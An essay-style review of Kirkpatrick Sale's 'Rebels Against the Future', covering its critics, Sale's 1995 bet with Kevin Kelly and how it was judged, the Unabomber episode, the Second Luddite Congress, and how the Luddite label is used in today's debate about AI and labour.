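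*Against Technology* (Jones, 2006) is about this mismatch. Jones thinks Sale inspired much of the neo-Luddism of the 1990s, and Salon (2003) also called *Rebels Against the Future* an important tract. Sale's book has one part on the Luddites and another on the neo-Luddites, and Jones objects that its argument that the two share a philosophy and a political purpose is "implicit in that structure". The phrase "second Industrial Revolution" likewise assumes a likeness between the first factories and the global economy that ought to be examined.

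In Jones's view, the arrangement conceals the change from an anonymous labour movement, which fought over wages and control of its trade, to a personal philosophy that anyone can adopt. He borrows the writer Edward Tenner's line that the indignation of producers has given way to the irritation of consumers. He also notes that Sale closed a 2001 talk in New York by adapting Marx's line that workers had nothing to lose but their chains, telling his audience that they had nothing to lose but the boxes on their desks.

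Yet Jones accepts one real historical link between the Luddites and opponents of global free trade. Some Luddites believed they were fighting the doctrine of laissez-faire as well as their employers, so these opponents had a political reason to claim them as predecessors. This supports Sale's argument about trade treaties more than his argument about computers.

Sale could answer that he never hid the difference. He calls the modern version "a philosophical kind of Luddism" and says its followers are not replicas of the original Luddites. He also quotes the economist Charles Cobb, who distinguishes Luddites concerned with "the particular effects of particular machines" from neo-Luddites concerned with how dependence on technology changes a whole society. Sale adds that the Luddites also felt their society changing, though they had seen two decades of industry and the neo-Luddites had seen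 two centuries.

This is a fair reply to the charge that he treats the two movements as one. But it also weakens his argument, because Cobb's description of the Luddites matches their letters and declarations and contradicts Sale's boldest claim, that they were fighting industrial society itself.

### Kelly's interview and the question of jobs

Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired*, a magazine enthusiastic about digital technology, interviewed Sale for its June 1995 issue. In CounterPunch's *2020* (2019), Sale recalled that the questions were hostile from the start but that Kelly let him set out his ideas. According to Christianity Today's *Questioning Progress*, Kelly began by asking what the Luddites had accomplished "other than arson and a lot of vandalism". Sale answered that they had raised the question of what industrial culture means and what harm it does. Kelly also pressed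 him on jobs, the Amish, whether people can refuse some technologies and keep others, and Sale's own use of technology.

The Amish are an awkward example for both Sale and Kelly. These Protestant farming communities decide together which devices to allow, based on how each would affect the community, which is close to what Sale recommends in his sixth lesson. But they have done this for generations inside an industrial state that has largely let them. They also use some industrial goods without adopting industrial values, which is hard to reconcile with Sale's view that each use draws the user further in. They are awkward for an enthusiast like Kelly because they have rejected a great deal of technology and their communities have survived.

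In the book, Sale had already acknowledged that neo-Luddites use telephones, faxes, photocopiers and jet planes, which he calls a contradiction that only the urgency of the cause can justify. A charge of hypocrisy proves little by itself, since a critic has to reach people somehow, but it is more serious for Sale because he holds that the computer changes the critic as well. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* found the whole exchange disturbing, as an example of a debate in which technology is either terrible or wonderful.

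Sale dismissed the idea that technology creates jobs as "hogwash". If he meant that computers would shrink employment, the official figures do not support him. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 125 million employed Americans in 1995, when unemployment averaged 5.6%, and about 161 million in 2024, when it averaged 4.0%. The share of people aged 16 and over with a job fell from about 63% to 60%, but the population had aged, and the share among those aged 25 to 54 stayed near 80%. Factory employment fell from about 17 million to fewer than 13 million.

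These totals don't show that computers created the new jobs, since the population grew by about a third over the same period. They also don't show whether a printer who lost his job in 1990 ever found another as good, which was Sale's complaint about the 6 million. The New Republic's *Neo-Luddism's Tech Skepticism* makes the related point that saying later wealth proved the Luddites wrong assumes that this wealth required other people to lose their jobs and crafts.

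### The bet

Sale wrote in the book that industrial civilization would collapse from its own excesses if resistance did not bring it down. Elon University records his timetable as "within not more than a few decades, perhaps sooner", after which alternative societies might have room to arise. Kelly asked for a date. Sale told CounterPunch that he had never thought about one, and that he blurted out 2020 because it sounded familiar from eye tests and seemed far away. Kelly then produced a cheque for $1,000. Sale matched it, though that was about all he had in his account, and they left both cheques with William Patrick, a book editor who had worked with each of them.

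Kelly (2021), in *Concluding our 25-year Bet*, quotes the terms. He bet that in 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of three disasters, and Sale had described each of them:

- an economic collapse that left the dollar, the yen and the mark worthless, many times worse than the Depression;
- a revolt by the poorest fifth within rich societies, and by poor nations against rich ones;
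- environmental catastrophe on a significant scale, with Australia unlivable because of the ozone hole and much of Africa because of diseases uncovered by deforestation.

When Sale retold the forecast in 2019, he included global warming and melting ice, which do not appear in the answer Kelly quotes. By then they supported his case much better than the ozone hole did. He admitted that the collapse had not come, but pointed to record heat, 65 countries at war and $247 trillion of global debt. *The Collapse of 2020* (Sale, 2020), a 57-page book published that January, argued that the collapse might be close.

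Patrick ruled on 31 December 2020, nine months into the pandemic. He decided the environmental question in Sale's favour, citing fires, floods, a record hurricane season and heat, and said the world was at least close to disaster. He easily decided the economic question in Kelly's favour, because the main currencies were steady and the Dow Jones share index had recently reached 30,000. He called war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale, weighing the growing middle class in China and India against terrorism, long wars, riots over policing and armed supporters of Donald Trump. Patrick called the overall result "a squeaker" but ruled for Kelly, because the bet's wording required all three disasters to converge.

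Kelly thought it was not that close. He considered the environmental forecast half true and the forecast of war plainly wrong, and he regretted having used the vague word "close". His argument about war is the stronger one, because Sale had predicted that the poor would rise against the rich, and most of Patrick's examples were other kinds of conflict.

Sale therefore lost on his most testable claim about industrial society. The looser timetable in his book has also failed, since three decades had passed by 2025. The round he won does little for his case against computers. Patrick remarked that environmental problems had far more to do with older industrial technology than with information technology, and that information technology might be the only hope of solving them. But the bet had no bearing on what the Luddites wanted, or on whether a machine can ruin a trade or a village while the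 currency holds its value. Most of the seven lessons don't depend on a collapse. The forecast mattered more to Sale's politics, because he had used the urgency of the cause to excuse the neo-Luddites' compromises and had little other explanation of how industrial society might end.

Sale refused to accept that he had lost. Kelly offered him double or nothing on the state of the world in 2045, but Sale did not take the offer. A year later he reportedly changed his mind about the first bet and agreed to pay $2,000, twice the original stake.

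## Reviews on publication and later use of the book

Four months before *Rebels Against the Future* came out, Sale smashed a computer on stage at New York's Town Hall during a forum run by the *Utne Reader*, an alternative magazine. In Elon University's extract from the Kelly interview, he recalls telling an audience of 1,500 how the "technosphere" was destroying the biosphere, then breaking the screen with one blow of a sledgehammer and moving on to the keyboard. He said it was "astonishing how good it made me feel."

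The hosts admired him. *Kirkpatrick Sale* (1995), a profile in Utne Reader from the same month, credited him with writing about radical ideas "sooner and better than anyone else". A year later, in the same magazine, Monika Bauerlein called the act "strictly performance" and pointed out that the Luddites had faced an army, while no police came for Sale. He risked nothing and made no demand of anyone, whereas a knitter who broke a frame risked penal transportation and wanted something from its owner. The stunt got Sale noticed, but it also encouraged the idea his history was meant to correct, that a Luddite is someone who hates machines.

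### What the reviewers thought

Two trade magazines that booksellers and librarians use to decide what to order disagreed about Sale's work. Kirkus Reviews called it "a rather odd book". Its reviewer accepted that the Luddites' conditions were appalling, but found their relevance to the present "doubtful" and Sale's remedies "unpersuasive". The Publishers Weekly reviewer thought Sale had done "a magnificent job of showing us the past", but wrongly placed Cartwright's mill in Nottingham instead of Yorkshire, so this praise is poor evidence that the history is accurate.

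Most of the other reviewers wrote for readers who already had a position on technology or capitalism. Jon Katz reviewed the book for *Wired*. Gorman wrote for the newspaper of the radical union Industrial Workers of the World, Shannon for the Australian socialist paper *Green Left*, and Reece for an ecological journal. Lionel Basney reviewed it for Christian readers in Christianity Today's *Books & Culture*. The critic Sanford Pinsker (1997) reviewed it for literary readers in *The Georgia Review*.

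Nearly all the reviewers liked the history. Gorman found it "interesting and enlightening", Reece thought Sale had a novelist's flair, and Basney said his research dispelled many myths. None of them checked it against the documents, and Gorman repeated some figures that needed checking. He wrote that because of industry, 57% of the country's children died before the age of five and a labourer's life expectancy fell to 18. Life expectancy in England as a whole was then around 40, so such figures can only describe the worst industrial districts. Basney was more careful. Before siding with Sale, he asked whether conditions had really been so bad and noted that conservative and liberal scholars read the inadequate data differently. Mokyr, the only economic historian among the reviewers, was the only one to reject Sale's picture of village life.

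Katz objected to the Luddites more than to Sale's research. In a passage that the political scientist Dave Karpf (2023) quotes, Katz wrote that their rebellion "accomplished absolutely nothing". That is wrong, since the hosiers made a concession on prices in 1811, and Shannon notes that employers also put off new machines and parishes paid more relief to the unemployed. He admits that these gains did not last.

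Reviewers' opinions of the parallel with the present followed their politics more closely. Sale lists six "currents" he finds in both industrial revolutions: the imposition of technology, the destruction of the past, the manufacture of needs, the service of the state, the ordeal of labour and the destruction of nature. Reece, an environmental activist, accepted the whole list and found the part about nature "compelling". Basney thought the two periods shared the economic theory that constant innovation backed by capital makes a better society in the long run.

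Shannon agreed that machines had done harm in both periods, but blamed their owners. He argued that Sale's own material weakened Sale's case, because it showed that the Luddites left alone machines whose owners paid a fair rate. Shannon's reading fits the evidence from the Midlands better than Sale's does. But Shannon also thought renewable energy was incompatible with capitalism, and private companies have since built a large industry on it.

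In Elon University's extract from his review, Katz says the real issue is people's "unstiflable desire" to create things, and he calls the idea of dismantling the new machinery "the silliest kind of sophistry". He concedes that some inventions are frightening and that the Earth seems to be in peril. He also predicts that Luddite beliefs, or 21st-century mutations of them, will soon be household words, which has proved more accurate than Sale's own forecast.

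Both supporters and opponents of Sale found his remedies unclear or incomplete. Kirkus Reviews called him "a little coy" about what he would do. Gorman, who considered the discussion of the neo-Luddites the most useful part of the book, complained that Sale "ends where he should begin". Sale saw little value in mass action, yet in several of his own cases, in France and India, mass protest had stopped or diverted a technology. A reader of The Sun praised his interview there but had "no clue", after reading the accompanying essay, how he proposed to address the problem. The reader ran a mail-order plant business whose yearly catalogue used up ten large trees, while its website used no paper.

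The reviewers' agreement that the book lacks a programme deserves more weight than their praise for its history, because a reader can check for a programme without consulting an archive. Reece comes closest to defending the book. He reports that Sale wanted any survivors of the collapse to have "some body of lore" about living in harmony with nature. The book could serve that purpose without a programme, but only if the collapse comes.

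### The Unabomber and the Second Luddite Congress

In 1995 the FBI asked Sale, among others, to read a manuscript by the Unabomber, Theodore Kaczynski. Kaczynski had killed three people and injured 23, and he offered to stop if a national publication printed his attack on industrial society. The *Washington Post* printed it on 19 September, just as Sale's article about it reached the newsstands. *Utne Reader* quotes Sale calling the manifesto "woodenly written" and "ill-argued", but also admitting that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views".

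In the extract in The Nation's *April 3, 1996* (2015), Sale agrees that reform cannot change a society's direction and that revolution may sometimes be necessary, but he cannot work out what kind of revolution the bomber wants. The bomber accepts in his manifesto that a change of attitudes might be enough, which Sale calls a "somewhat peculiar position" for a man who had been killing people. In a later article on the case, the political theorist Sean Fleming lists Sale among those who thought Kaczynski was insincere in claiming to fight for nature.

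Virginia Postrel, who edited Reason, the magazine that carried Mokyr's review, used Sale's article on the manifesto against him. She placed the manifesto in a long line of writing that includes Sale's, and quoted his remark that it was the work of "a rational and serious man". She acknowledged that Sale defended the bomber's message and not his methods. Sale's publisher used the case to promote the paperback, which went on sale two weeks after Kaczynski's arrest. Its page for the book presents Sale as challenging Bill Gates on one side and the Unabomber on the other. The publisher also advertised "bets, barbs, and grudging praise" from *Wired*, *The New York Times*, *Newsweek* and *The New Yorker* (the bet was Kelly's), which is evidence of publicity rather than approval.

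Sale accepted attacks on property but not on people. He told The Sun that violence against people had cost the Luddites support. He agreed with some of Kaczynski's opinions, but this did not commit him to Kaczynski's methods. However, Sale's argument about losing support applies only to people who need it, and Kaczynski did not need support to mail bombs from a cabin.

The arrest came days before the Second Luddite Congress, which opened at a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996. Scott Savage, a Quaker who edited the magazine *Plain*, organized the congress. Sale gave the keynote and chaired the last working session. Basney, who attended, counted 250 delegates. One introduced himself as "one of the enemy" because he worked for an engineering firm. According to E Magazine's *Plain and Simple*, most delegates had driven there, and some ran websites.

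Accounts of the first congress differed. Glenn (1996), in *Beardless in Barnesville*, wrote that the original Luddites had held their only convention in Nottinghamshire, 184 years earlier to the day. Basney wrote that there had been no congress, only a gathering of perhaps a thousand people at Stockport, in Cheshire, who planned to meet again more formally.

The audience asked Sale which machines he had used to write and publish his books. Glenn thought the one thing everyone there shared was a fear of hypocrisy. The mood improved after two hours of mostly silent Quaker worship, and the delegates drafted a Statement of Means, in which they affirmed that people's needs exceed those of machines and recommended times of rest and "fasting from production and consumption". Unlike the letter to Mr Smith, the statement contained no demands on any employer or government.

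The delegates rejected violence, but E Magazine reports that one of them asked whether nonviolence could include vandalizing the machines cutting down the last virgin forests. Under Sale's distinction between property and people, it could. The congress came closer to a usable answer on how to choose technologies. Many delegates wanted local communities to decide which ones to accept, and Basney quotes Wendell Berry's version of this view, "I am not 'against technology' so much as I am for community."

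### Merchant's Luddites

According to Salon, Nicols Fox's *Against the Machine* (2002) acknowledged *Rebels Against the Future* as a guiding influence. But Brian Merchant, a technology journalist who published *Blood in the Machine* in 2023, did more than Sale to revive interest in the Luddites in the 2020s.

In his review of Merchant's book, Karpf compared it with Sale's, which he had read in college and did not recall as particularly memorable. He thought Sale's book "landed with a thud", partly because Sale was "reflexively anti-technology" and insisted that people were doomed unless they learned to live simply. That understates the response to a book that drew so many reviews and arguments, but Karpf has a good point about timing. In 1995 the technology industry affected most people mainly through Windows 95, AOL and the Netscape browser.

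Merchant presents the Luddites as workers who lacked power. In Karpf's summary, they wanted fair wages, protection for their trade and a share of the profits from new machines, and they turned to sabotage because the law forbade them to organize. Merchant's modern examples include Chris Smalls, who organized a union at an Amazon warehouse, and Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher who lost her job at Google in a dispute over a critical paper. Neither lives off the grid. Shannon and Gorman had wanted much the same emphasis from Sale in the 1990s.

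Merchant keeps Sale's claim that the Luddites did not oppose machinery as such, and much of his picture of village life. In the 99% Invisible interview *Blood in the Machine*, he says that cloth workers often worked at home for about 30 hours a week, walked in their gardens when they liked and had little farms for extra food. Rule's and Mokyr's objections to Sale's golden age apply to this account too. Karpf therefore overstates the contrast between Merchant's book about labour and Sale's pastoral one. Karpf also admires the way Merchant moves between Luddite weavers and Amazon warehouses throughout, but Jones's complaint about the arrangement of Sale's book could apply to this method too.

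Sale and Merchant differ more in what they want people to do. Because Sale believes that technologies have built-in values, he has to oppose the computer itself. Merchant objects to the employer's power to decide how a machine will be used, which workers can bargain over. In Scientific American's *What the Luddites Can Teach Us about AI*, he says that early machinery was often not good enough to replace people, but that owners used the threat of it to push wages down, and he sees a parallel with AI. His interviewer pointed out that the Luddites had no right to bargain collectively, whereas Hollywood's writers and actors were then on strike.

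This account fits the Nottinghamshire knitters, who negotiated all winter while they broke frames. It is less useful against a machine that its operators welcome but that poisons a river, and environmental harm was Sale's main subject. Karpf also defines a Luddite very broadly, as someone who "thinks about power" and asks how society will distribute new wealth, which would include most trade unionists. He calls Merchant's history uncontroversial among specialists, overlooking the long disagreement between Thompson and Thomis.

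### The Luddites in the debate about AI

By 2026 Americans were using "Luddite" both as an insult and as a term of pride. WXPR's *Get with the times* (2026), a report from the public broadcaster NPR, quotes David Friedberg, an investor and White House adviser, who dismissed the fear that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". The reporter answers him with Merchant, who says that real Luddites oppose technology "being used to exploit people", and relies on Binfield for the history, but does not mention Sale. The report wrongly says that newly arrived power looms and knitting frames threatened Nottingham's craftsmen. It therefore misses one of the best facts in Merchant's favour, that the knitters already made their living on frames.

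In *Teach like a Luddite*, written for an American education magazine, Logan, Nichols and Garcia (2025) apply the Luddite model to teaching. They argue that companies have promised to save teachers time since the automated testing machines of the 1920s, but that some of these products have instead left teachers managing the technology. Companies now make the same promise about generative AI. The authors want teachers to decide on their educational goals first and then question, negotiate over or refuse each tool, which is close to Sale's sixth lesson. But they take their history from Thompson and Randall. They also say that the Luddites welcomed the draw bench, an odd example for textile workers because it is a device for pulling metal through a die.

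Andi Zeisler, in Salon in July 2026, likewise defends the Luddites as a "historical labor uprising" and credits Merchant with correcting the record. All three pieces share Sale's central claim, but each draws it from Merchant or the historians. Recent protesters also share Sale's liking for theatrical protest, though they need not have learned it from him. 404 Media's *Being a Luddite Is Fun Again* describes about a hundred people in pointed hats marching through Lower Manhattan that July, chanting against AI and urging onlookers to put away their phones.

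Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, which shares its title with Fox's book, is a closer successor to Sale's wider case against industrial civilization. Repp explains in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth* that the "Machine" is modernity itself, a set of cultural forces that Kingsnorth traces to the collapse of Christendom. AI is only one of its products, along with cars, smartphones and lawnmowers. Repp finds the revolution Kingsnorth wants slightly vague, as reviewers had found the one Sale wanted.
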